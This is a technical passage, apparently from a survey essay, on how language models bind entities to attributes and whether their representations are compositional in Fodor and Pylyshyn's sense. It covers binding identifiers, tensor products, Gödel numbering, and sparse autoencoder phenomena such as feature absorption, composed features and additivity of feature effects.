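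They summarised the mixture in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve, wider for groups in the middle, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula's predicted distribution of answers had an average similarity of 0.95 to the Gemma model's, where 1 means identical. An exact positional pointer alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. But the bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so position still matters considerably if it is treated as approximate. These figures come from the artificial conflicts between the mechanisms. In ordinary text the mechanisms agree and can compensate for one another's errors.

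Adding filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one even less precise for early groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) located two of these mechanisms in the comparison between queries and keys. They used lists of nine objects in labelled boxes. For each head, they measured how queries and keys vary together when the box is the right one and when it isn't, and took the difference. In Llama 3.1-8B, order occupied two or three dimensions and the identity of the queried object nine or ten. Swapping two boxes' keys within either subspace moved some of the head's attention from the right box to the other, and swapping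 within both moved most of it. Swapping within random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The test questions were about objects that the researchers had not used to find the order subspace, so the subspace is not tied to particular words.

### When one position has to hold two bindings

A token's vector can hold information about more than one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or ambition. From the vectors of the tokens that describe one character, they could read that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well.

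The model uses different codes for the current character's traits and the previous character's. The probe weights for the same trait in the two codes have a correlation of only 0.11. If one code were a rotated copy of the other, traits with similar weights in the first would also have similar weights in the second, but the correlation between these similarities is just 0.34. This counts against the simplest kind of echo feature, in which a single rotation produces the duplicates. A matrix that distorts distances could still relate the two codes.

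The model also uses the two codes for different questions. It uses its record of the previous character to answer who came after Alice. To find out whether anyone is tall, it uses only the vectors at each character's own tokens, although the answer can also be read from the vectors at the next character's tokens.

Bogdan and Lindsey then looked for a sentence that would force two complete bindings onto one token. Their example is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer to "What does Bob prepare?" is "drinks". The two verbs in each sentence share an object that comes only at the end, so the model has to connect "food" to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming at that one token. Open-weight models performed near chance on such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle them.

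We would expect these failures if the identifiers were additive, because adding two bindings in one vector loses the information about which is which. Some models succeed, so they must have another method or a way to avoid the problem. Bogdan and Lindsey leave open which.

### Why a dictionary may miss identifiers

An identifier encodes information by reference rather than by value. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that a search for meaningful features could therefore miss the identifier, or find a direction that cannot be interpreted in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. They call such hidden structure "dark matter".

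Interpreters usually name a feature by collecting the texts that most activate it and looking for what they have in common. For i₂, they would find Bob and Thailand in one text, a jar and some jam in another, and no common topic. Identifiers that encode order are easier to recognize, because a careful interpreter might notice that every item is the second of its kind. But an identifier can bind items without encoding their order. And since identifiers can vary continuously, an autoencoder might divide their range into several features, or merge them with the words they mark. These are predictions about what training would produce, not results.

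Even a dictionary with a clean feature for every identifier would leave something out. The identifiers for names and countries are different vectors, and it is W_Q and W_K that determine which ones match. If the features at the searching position have directions vᵢ and strengths aᵢ, and those at the earlier position have directions vⱼ and strengths bⱼ, the attention score, apart from constants and the error in the reconstruction, is

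score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (W_Qvᵢ) · (W_Kvⱼ)

The connection is in the terms for pairs of features, which neither list contains. But researchers can calculate these terms from the two lists and the model's weights, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues cite several groups that already analyse attention through pairs of sparse features. So dictionaries may still help to find syntax across positions if researchers analyse the lists together.

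Dawlah and colleagues ran the closest experimental test, using a different kind of sparse dictionary. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, it has one direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word or piece. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varied who acted on whom, and balanced word order across active, passive and other constructions. They then approximated the model's vector at the end of each sentence with 16 directions from the dictionary. The table shows how often a probe identified the role correctly (chance is 50%).

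| Information available to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The 16 word directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| What the word directions leave out | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

The sparse description loses nearly all of the vector's information about roles. A sparse autoencoder might do better, because it learns its directions from the activations and isn't restricted to words. The high scores for the whole vector also count against the strongest version of the view that syntax lies between positions, since one position is enough to recover the role here.

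However, they may not reflect a general code for roles. A probe trained on two of the noun pairs scored 28% on a third, which is worse than chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up of the probe. The word part of the vector also sometimes matters for binding. When they removed its ten strongest directions at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the model's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, but it could still recall which people the sentence mentioned.

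### Whether attention provides real pointers

Computers routinely build expressions from pointers. To store "John loves Mary", a program can use a record with three addresses, for the relation, the lover and the loved. Swapping the last two gives "Mary loves John". The record has its own address, so another record can point to it to store "Bill thinks that John loves Mary". Such a program is a standard example of symbol processing, even though the record contains an address for "Mary" and not the word itself.

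Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that the links in a Connectionist network are "generalized pointers" of this kind. As they describe it, a link multiplies one unit's activity by a weight and passes the result to another unit. Learning can change the weights, which are the network's only form of memory, but while the network runs, each link connects the same two units with the same strength, whatever the units represent.

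In attention, by contrast, the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on their current vectors, so changing the vectors can redirect it. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped two identifiers, a question about Bob produced Alice's country, although no weight had changed. In the "beer" experiment, the copied vector led the model to whatever drink came first in the new story, so activity was not just spreading along a fixed path. The Connectionist machine also needs a new path for each new conjunction, whereas the same W_Q and W_K work for any name and country with matching identifiers.

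Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a neural network can implement a Classical system, so an opponent can't show that attention is just a more elaborate arrangement of links merely by pointing out that W_Q and W_K consist of fixed weights.

Binding may not require attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". Exchanging the estimated identifiers switched the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in an MLP, which has no attention. The MLP received the whole sequence as one long vector, so the comparison took place inside a single vector. Li and Webb don't know how the MLP does this. A plain MLP has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about the second word doesn't automatically apply to the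 seventh, whereas attention uses the same matrices at every position.

Their other results are less favourable to a Classical reading. When each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, exchanging identifiers switched the answer in just 44% of cases. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the figure was 23%. In a related task, models had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with new tokens. Some models trained on a small vocabulary, with every token always in the same role, failed when the roles were reversed. A Classical machine must operate on structure, but these networks could also learn associations between particular tokens and roles. Li and Webb found that which they learned depended largely on the variety of the training data.

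A positional pointer is also less precise than a computer's address, which picks out one memory cell. In a list of 20 groups, the pointer may select a group next to the right one. Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat this imprecision as a limit on memory, as they did with people's trouble with deeply nested sentences.

It is less clear that the pointers build expressions. A shared identifier groups words without ordering them. That is enough for Alice and France, because a person can live in a country but not the reverse. In "Alice praised Bob", a shared identifier would not specify who praised whom unless it took a different form for each role. Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers for names and countries do differ, but names and countries are also different kinds of word, so these experiments can't show whether the difference encodes a role.

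The group would also need its own address before another expression could refer to it. The closest experimental example is the identifier that Prakash and colleagues found for sentences about visibility. It appears to stand for a relation between two characters, and later tokens can look it up. Their evidence about what the model retrieves is preliminary, and they could not determine the exact content because each story had only two characters.

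## Whether constituents must be present in the complex representation

A computer record for "John loves Mary" can hold the address of "Mary" instead of the word, but the word still exists elsewhere in memory. A single vector that encodes the whole sentence is a harder case, because the vector for Mary may not exist anywhere while the system holds the sentence. The rule in Fodor and Pylyshyn's footnote, F[P&Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]), allows two readings. R could be a relation between two states that both exist, as when one word stands next to another. It could also be a function that takes two states and returns a third, after which the original two may no longer exist. The dispute is over whether such a function is enough for combinatorial syntax.

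### Fodor and McLaughlin's argument

Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991), argued against Smolensky's tensor products that constituents must be present in the complex representation. They relied on the distinction between a symbol type, such as the letter A, and its tokens, or particular instances. To token a symbol is to produce an instance of it. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their central stipulation that one expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Written formulas meet this condition, because writing "A&B" requires writing an "A".

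The argument then runs as follows:

1. To explain systematic thought and inference, a theory needs processes that respond to the constituents of a representation.
2. A process can respond only to what is physically there.
3. When a network encodes "John loves Mary" as a tensor product, what is there is a set of activation levels. The vectors for John and Mary, from which one could calculate those levels, are not there.
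4. So the network's processes can't respond to John and Mary as constituents, and tensor products don't explain systematicity.

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the constituents of a tensor product representation are typically not present in it, so if a network using such representations behaves as though it responds to their constituents, "that's a miracle". They granted that tensor products have constituents in an extended sense, but accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that only represents it, as the phrase "a round table" represents something round without being round.

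The earlier example with John = (1, 2) and Mary = (2, −1) illustrates the third step. The code for "John loves Mary" was [3 2; 1 −1], and John's vector, (1, 2), is not one of its rows or columns. Whether it appears there depends on the role vectors.

| Subject role | Object role | Code for "John loves Mary" | Columns of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | [1 2; 2 −1] | John; Mary |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | [3 2; 1 −1] | John + Mary; Mary |
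| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | [−1 2; 2 1] | Neither John nor Mary |

With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tensor product just puts the two vectors side by side, which is as Classical as writing. With the roles in the bottom row, neither vector appears explicitly, but 0.6 times the first column plus 0.8 times the second gives (1, 2). Units in a network respond to weighted sums of their inputs, so a later unit could detect John about as easily in any of the three codes. It is hard to see why this would be ordinary causation in the top row but not in the bottom one. Aydede complains that Fodor and McLaughlin treat the need for literal tokens as obvious and hardly argue for it, although it is an empirical claim.

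### Parts that explain without being separate causes

In his reply, Smolensky granted that the activations and weights are the only causes, but he held that the constituents explain why those causes produce the result they do. McLaughlin (1997) set out to answer part of this reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*.

Suppose a network has to turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", using the codes in the middle row of the table. It can keep the first column and replace the second with the first minus the second. This turns [3 2; 1 −1] into the correct code, [3 1; 1 2]. A complete causal account would refer only to four numbers and some weights, and would not explain why the same weights also work for Sue and Bill. The explanation, which refers to constituents, is that the first column is always the sum of the two people's vectors and the second is always the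 object's vector.

In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (online 2022), Guarini uses Smolensky's idea of a two-level architecture to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system.

A Classicist can object that Fodor and Pylyshyn required structure to be a cause, and that Smolensky has given this up. But the same objection applies to a tape machine, where ink or voltage causes each step and "A" matters only through its physical properties. If being physically realised at a lower level disqualified constituents as causes, it would disqualify written ones too. A better test is whether changing a constituent changes the outcome in the right way. McCoy and colleagues' edits in a language model passed this test by moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists.

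### Containing a part and being able to recover it

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, named the two options. In a scheme with concatenative compositionality, every token of a complex expression literally contains a token of each constituent. More exactly, some part or feature of the complex token meets the criteria for being an instance of the constituent. Functional compositionality drops this requirement. It asks only for general, effective and reliable processes that build expressions from their constituents and break them down again.

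His example of the latter uses Gödel numbers, which encode logical formulas as whole numbers. Let "not" be 3 and P be 5. The number for "not P" is

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Anyone can recover the constituents, 3 and 5, by counting how many times 2 and 3 divide 1944. The answer is unique because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. But the numeral "1944" doesn't contain a 5. As van Gelder observes, every 5 has a flat top, and no part of "1944" has one.

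Van Gelder held that Classical theorists are committed to concatenation and that connectionists were increasingly doing without it. The vectors in connectionist networks still have internal structure, which is the pattern of activity across the units, and expressions with similar grammar tend to get similar vectors. A process that responds to those similarities would be sensitive to structure without finding any symbols inside the vector. Van Gelder admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to build such processes. He thought the best argument for the Classical side was that such processes might prove unworkable for the full range of human thought.

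Constituents can also be recoverable from codes that have no combinatorial structure. Suppose a network gave each of a million sentences its own random vector. A decoder with the complete list could recover the words every time, although the codes for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have nothing in common. Requiring a general process rules this out only when the number of sentences is unlimited, because a list can cover any finite set. Even a general decoder may recover information that the network never uses.

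### Making sentences passive without taking them apart

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), Chalmers tried to show by experiment that a network can use such structure directly. He described the experiment more fully in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). He combined five names and five verbs into 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", each with a passive version, such as "Michael is loved by John".

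He encoded them with a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a type of network that Jordan Pollack had designed. It compresses three vectors of 13 numbers into one vector of the same size, and learns to rebuild the original three from it. The output can serve as an input to another compression, so the network can encode trees. For a passive sentence, it first compresses "is loved" and "by John" separately, and then combines the results with "Michael".

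A separate network then learned to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the results were equally good for turning passives into actives. Memorizing the 75 training pairs would not have produced correct outputs for the other 50 sentences.

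Chalmers conceded that a network which first extracted the words and then rearranged them would merely implement a Classical system. His network transformed one compressed vector into another without first extracting the words, which he took as a direct counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim.

The result is narrower than a score of 100% suggests, because the encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, including those that were new to the second network. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that the encoder generalised only to a limited extent when it trained on a sample of them. The 75 sentences were also built from five names, so every name had almost certainly occurred as both subject and object.

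Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, set a harder test. Their network turned formulas of the form "if A then B" into "not A, or B", and back. They trained it on the 126 inferences that used only the symbols p, q and r, then tested it on 162 that contained a new symbol, s. It got all of them right in each of five runs. The network had some help, because the vector for s came from another network that had been given the information that s was a proposition. Niklasson and van Gelder defend this by pointing out that a person can't use a new word properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb.

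There is still a question about how different direct transformation is from extraction. The rule that swapped John and Mary amounts to multiplying the code by one matrix:

[3 2; 1 −1] × [1 1; 0 −1] = [3 1; 1 2]

That matrix is the sum of two others. One unbinds the subject and rebinds it as the object, and the other does the reverse:

[1 1; −1 −1] + [0 0; 1 0] = [1 1; 0 −1]

So a network can get the same result as extracting John's vector and rebinding it, without ever producing that vector separately as an intermediate state. Attention heads do have an intermediate state, since a head reduces the vector it reads to a shorter one before mapping it back to the size of the residual stream. If a head unbound the subject this way, John's vector could be present inside the head but absent from the stream.

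### Whether systematicity has to be necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin's second argument would apply even if every such network worked. They held that people's abilities are systematic as a matter of law, so a theory has to explain why systematicity is necessary, and a network that happens to be systematic doesn't explain this. The architecture allows one to wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but it equally allows one to wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated zSq.

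Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that this doesn't make human systematicity an accident. He thought a full explanation would name a property that makes networks systematic and show that it reliably develops under different conditions of upbringing. In his view, connectionists had supplied the property but not the account of development. Aydede adds that the argument about wiring would also apply to a network that implements a Classical system, since it too could have been wired differently.

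A language model develops through training. Li and Webb's small networks learned either a general mechanism or associations between particular tokens and roles, depending largely on how varied their training data was. The demand for an account of development is therefore serious, but requiring constituents to be literally present in the complex representation would not meet it, because a model could store its words side by side and still learn to use them only in familiar combinations.

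### A new kind of Classical system

Aydede thinks both sides are wrong about what makes a system Classical. He begins by describing propositional logic without mentioning any notation. The logic has atomic sentences and operations that form negations, conjunctions and disjunctions. Different inputs or operations must give different outputs, and there must be a procedure for recovering the inputs and the operation from each output. Any set of physical marks that meets these conditions is a notation for the logic. Printed formulas meet them by containing their parts, but Gödel numerals meet them without containing theirs. Aydede sees no reason beyond stipulation to say that printed formulas have syntax and Gödel numerals only represent it.

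He treats sensitivity to structure in the same way. A machine responds to whatever physical property makes a token count as a conjunction, never to the abstract property of being one. That physical property may be a shape on paper or, in Chalmers's networks, a location in the space of possible vectors. If the vectors had no such property, it would be a miracle that a network could transform new sentences correctly. If they have one, the network is sensitive to structure in the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

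It follows that concatenation is unnecessary, contrary to Fodor and McLaughlin. It also follows that the networks of Chalmers and Smolensky, if they can be made to work on a large enough scale, are a new way of having a language of thought rather than an alternative to one. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter, literal reading of "part". He argues that Smolensky's representations do have syntactic parts.

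Aydede's strongest reason for dropping concatenation is that the arguments for a language of thought never relied on it. Systematicity, productivity and coherent reasoning require representations with syntax and processes that respond to it, but they don't require the parts to be stored in a particular way. On this view, the co-tokening rule is stricter than systematic thought requires.

Aydede acknowledges, though, that literal parts have a practical advantage. To infer B from "A or B" and "not A", a system has to recognise that the A in one premise is the same as the A in the other. When both premises contain a token of A, it can compare the tokens. When each premise is a compressed vector, the compression has to preserve the identity of A in a form that the next step can use, however long A is. Aydede did not know whether networks could do this in general. The Classicists also held to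 their position. *On being systematically connectionist*, from the 1990s, reports that no major Classicist was known to have conceded the point in print, and *Systematicity redux* (2009) still defended the original challenge.

### What it takes for a feature to be in a sum

In the autoencoder's equation, each active feature contributes a term, aᵢvᵢ. Adding these terms merges them into a single vector, so they do not stay separate as the letters in a written word do.

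The toy dictionary from the opening section shows what can go wrong. Its first three directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a model adds features 1 and 2, each with strength 1, to get (1, 1). The encoder weights from that example give feature 1 a strength of 0.25, feature 2 a strength of 0 and feature 3 a strength of 1.25. The decoder then computes

0.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1)

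The reconstruction is perfect, but the list omits a feature that the model added and includes one that it didn't. The model can therefore add a feature to a sum without measurement detecting it there. Later layers receive only the numbers (1, 1), so how the sum was produced makes no difference to them.

Each Gödel number has only one prime factorisation, so there is no ambiguity about which symbols it encodes. Sums of overlapping feature directions come close to being this unambiguous only when few features are active. Whether a feature is "present" therefore depends on the dictionary and on how many features can be active at once, whereas an "A" written on paper is present whatever other letters the alphabet contains.

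Even if every active feature is present, a plain sum of features doesn't represent how they are arranged. Chalmers attributed the same lack in simpler networks to their tying each concept to fixed units. He argued that to represent structure, a concept's representation has to be movable, meaning that it changes with the concept's place in the whole. A sparse dictionary instead gives each feature one direction that is the same in every context. If a model's representation of John does move, the dictionary can capture this only by having several features for John.

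### Role-specific features and recovered fillers

Suppose the model encodes sentences as sums of tensor products. The term for "John as subject" is then in the sum for every sentence with John as its subject, so it satisfies the co-tokening rule as well as any sparse feature can. But explaining systematicity requires a constituent common to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and only the first contains this term. The filler vector for John is common to both, but it need not appear on its own in either.

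A strict Classicist would say that the filler exists only after something has unbound it, and that before then there is only a vector from which one could calculate it. This position is consistent, but it also excludes sparse features, because their activation strengths exist only after the researcher runs an encoder that the model itself never runs.

A more liberal critic would count a feature as present if a weighted sum of the model's activations can detect it. By that standard, fillers are present too, because one weighted sum is enough to unbind a role and check its filler, as Zhang and McCoy's constructed autoencoder showed. Anyone who accepts sparse features on these grounds would need a further reason to reject fillers.

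The liberal test needs a limit, because there are endlessly many weighted sums and a model uses few of them. The natural limit is to count only the sums that the model's own weights respond to. For role-specific features, this means checking whether later layers process "John as subject" and "John as object" in partly the same way. If the two features have separate effects, John is not a constituent for the model, even though a researcher may be able to recover John from both.

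Token positions offer a strict Classicist more candidates for constituents. The co-tokening rule requires a constituent to exist whenever the whole does, but not in any particular place. While a transformer processes the end of a sentence, the vectors it computed at "John" and "Mary" are still available to attention. Each vector also contains information about the words before it, so "Mary" after "John loves" has a different vector from "Mary" at the start of a sentence. The model would still have to treat the two as tokens of one type.

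## Whether the meanings of active features combine predictably

If a model treats two occurrences of "Mary" as tokens of one type, it has to give them roughly the same meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this requirement compositionality. For features to function like words, each should contribute the same meaning regardless of which other features are active.

There are two ways to test whether the meanings of active features combine predictably. One is to add compatible content to a text and check whether the features already active stay active. For example, a feature for shovels should be active on "shovel" and also in "yellow shovel". The other is to remove features inside the model, alone and in combination, and check whether their effects on its output add up. A dictionary could pass either test and fail the other. Its shovel feature might stay active in every phrase, while later layers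 respond to it differently next to "yellow". Or the context might change which features are active, but their effects might be additive whenever they are.

### Whether features stay active

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak test the hypothesis that active sets combine by union:

active set for "yellow shovel" ≈ active set for "yellow" ∪ active set for "shovel"

They first checked whether autoencoders can behave this way at all. They trained autoencoders on artificial 50-dimensional vectors, each a sum of directions from a known set of up to 100 nearly perpendicular ones. Each direction was included independently with probability 0.2. They then compared the active set for the sum of two directions with the union of the active sets for each direction alone. Recall (the share of expected features that were active) and precision (the share of active features that were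 expected) were mostly between 0.8 and 1. In 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 directions, dictionaries that were far too small scored badly, but scores rose sharply once the dictionary size approached the number of directions. So sparsity pressure alone doesn't prevent active sets from combining by union. But the directions in these tests occurred independently, unlike the concepts in real text.

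For language models, Bolik and colleagues built 200 noun phrases that grow by up to five adjectives, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and read the active set at the noun. Their measure is the share of the bare noun's features that disappear:

lost rate = (features active on the bare noun but not on the noun in the longer phrase) ÷ (features active on the bare noun)

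If 80 features are active on "shovel" and 32 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the lost rate is 40%. Measured rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They were lowest in early layers, and in deeper layers a single adjective deactivated about half of the noun's features. The pattern was broadly similar in eight models: five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

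Some autoencoders cannot pass this test, regardless of what the model does. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. If k is 32 and "yellow" adds eight new features, the autoencoder must drop eight old ones, which is a lost rate of 25% even if the model's vector still contains everything it did before. GPT-2's autoencoders are top-k, so their losses are poor evidence about the model. The Gemma and Mistral autoencoders use thresholds instead and can activate more features when there is more to represent, but they lost features too.

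Some of the loss may come from word position rather than from the meanings of "yellow" and "shovel". The noun directly follows "a" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". A feature for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off when an adjective comes between them. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually removes more features than later ones do. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the first adjective changes a bare noun into a described one, and that further adjectives only extend the description.

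They also looked for the lost features in earlier layers, using the same autoencoder. About 60% of the features lost in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used them. The proportion was lower for early and late layers, so earlier use can't account for all of the loss.

Another check uses the weighted sum that the encoder computes before applying the threshold. A strongly negative sum would suggest that something in the vector opposes the feature, while a sum near zero would suggest that the feature's direction is absent. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had sums near zero at the noun, while in Mistral almost all had negative sums. The near-zero group also includes sums just below the threshold, so a feature that weakens only slightly can count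 as lost.

A lost rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the meaning has changed. Bolik and colleagues found that texts with overlapping active sets often share a topic, such as political conferences. But the overlap between a category and its members had almost no correlation with people's judgements of how typical each member is (people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for example). Overlap followed the model's own measure of similarity more closely than it did human judgements.

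### Absorbed features

A feature can be inactive even though its content remains in the vector. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe how training for sparsity causes this. Suppose a model's vector for the word "short" is p + c, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". A dictionary with one feature for each direction would need both features active on this word. Because "short" always starts with S, a dictionary can use one active feature instead of two by learning p + c as the direction for "short" and leaving "starts with S" inactive there.

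If p and c are perpendicular and have length 1, then p + c has length √2. A single feature of length 1 can reconstruct it with a strength of about 1.41, while two separate features need a total strength of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the merged feature. The "starts with S" feature still works for other words, but it doesn't activate on the word that the merged feature covers, and its label doesn't show this exception. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

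A small experiment with four directions produced feature absorption. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the more general direction into the more specific one.

Chanin and colleagues then found a real case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. The word feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the general feature normally would. Removing the word feature greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they took out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest made no significant difference. They found absorption in all of the hundreds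 of autoencoders they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the mathematical argument compares dictionaries within one simple family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary would absorb features.

The penalty can also hide the specific features instead of the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) studies dictionaries that represent several fruits by a shared "fruit" direction and drop what distinguishes apples from pears. Suppose that k fruits are active, that the distinctive part of each has size α, and that every active feature costs λ. Using one feature instead of k saves λ(k − 1) and adds an error of kα². The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

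λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the result changes at λ = 0.375. The same vector can therefore yield a list of separate fruits or just "fruit", depending on the λ that the experimenter chooses.

### Composed features

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but the penalty can also favour a merged feature for concepts that merely often occur together, as with the "blue square" feature in Leask and colleagues' imaginary dictionary. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this with items that each had one of two properties from one set and one of two from another, like a colour and a shape. Their autoencoders mostly learned the pairs instead of the four properties. Even when 75% of the items had only one property, many autoencoders learned pairs. Anders and colleagues expect the effect to fade with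 larger sets, because two sets of n properties form n² pairs, so each pair becomes rare compared with the properties in it.

Evidence suggests that large dictionaries for real models contain composed features. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse by repeating information already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once. They also tested the parts into which they had split features such as "Einstein". Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled features that an ordinary dictionary of similar size learns directly.

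The content "German" may have its own active feature on one input and be represented only by the "Einstein" feature on another. In a Classical language, the word "German" doesn't disappear from sentences that contain "Mary", even if "Mary" refers to a German.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the additive decoder. Adding a feature for stars to a feature for coffee can't distinguish the company Starbucks from a text that happens to mention both, so the dictionary needs a separate Starbucks feature. Koromilas and colleagues added terms to the decoder for interactions between features, which improved the accuracy of probes trained on the features by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. However, "Starbucks" is more like an idiom than an ordinary phrase, because nobody could work out its meaning from stars and coffee. Interaction terms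 also don't restore information about order, because the same feature strengths still produce the same vector.

### Which explanation fits the lost features

Absorption and composition would both explain why union works for artificial vectors but fails for language. In Bolik and colleagues' artificial data, no direction implied another and few pairs of directions occurred together often, so merging features had little benefit for the autoencoder.

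Absorption fits the noun phrases less well. The word "short" always starts with S, but a shovel need not be yellow, and "yellow shovel" is probably too rare to have its own feature, so a broader feature, such as one for coloured tools, would have to take over. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma autoencoders use a design called Matryoshka that is meant to reduce it. Successively larger portions of the dictionary must each rebuild the vector alone, which encourages the smallest portion to keep its general features. The losses were still similar to those in other autoencoders. This is only moderate evidence, since the other autoencoders belonged to other models, and a design that reduces absorption may not remove it.

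The encoder's weighted sums cannot rule out absorption either. An absorbing encoder might detect "starts with S" by computing (p − c) · x, which gives 1 when x = p and 0 when x = p + c, although p is fully present both times. A sum near zero could therefore mean either that the content is gone or that another feature has absorbed it. To tell these apart, one would have to look for the missing content in the features that replaced the lost ones, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

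A third possible cause is interference. Because feature directions overlap, adding "yellow" could push the encoder's sum for a noun feature below its threshold by accident. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random feature directions to the noun's vector. In the Gemma models, the simulated losses were similar in size to the real ones in some early and middle layers, but they did not grow with depth as the real losses do. Interference is therefore probably only part of the cause.

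If the list of features is at fault, a dictionary built differently might combine its features more cleanly. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) assigned a block of ten numbers to each of a set of chosen concepts, such as blond hair or being on horseback. They fitted the blocks to 1,500 prompt embeddings from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair in scenes whose training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though other parts of the images sometimes changed too, and they say the task may be easy. Still, at least some concepts make a constant contribution when researchers choose the units instead of leaving the choice to a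 sparsity penalty.

### Whether effects add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the other approach and left the text unchanged. For each prompt, they selected the 16 strongest features at one layer and position. They kept a subset S of these, subtracted the contribution aᵢvᵢ of each of the others, and left the rest of the vector alone, including the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. They then let the model finish and recorded a score, g(S), such as how much more likely it made the correct verb than the wrong one.

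Effects are additive if each feature changes the score by a fixed amount θᵢ whichever others are present:

g(S) = constant + the sum of θᵢ over the features in S

Ma and colleagues measure the departure from this with an additivity residual:

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best additive prediction) ÷ (variance of g(S) across subsets)

A residual of 0 means that the features' individual effects explain all of the variance, and a residual of 0.05 means that they explain 95% of it.

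| Features kept | Score | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| Feature 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 9 | 8 |

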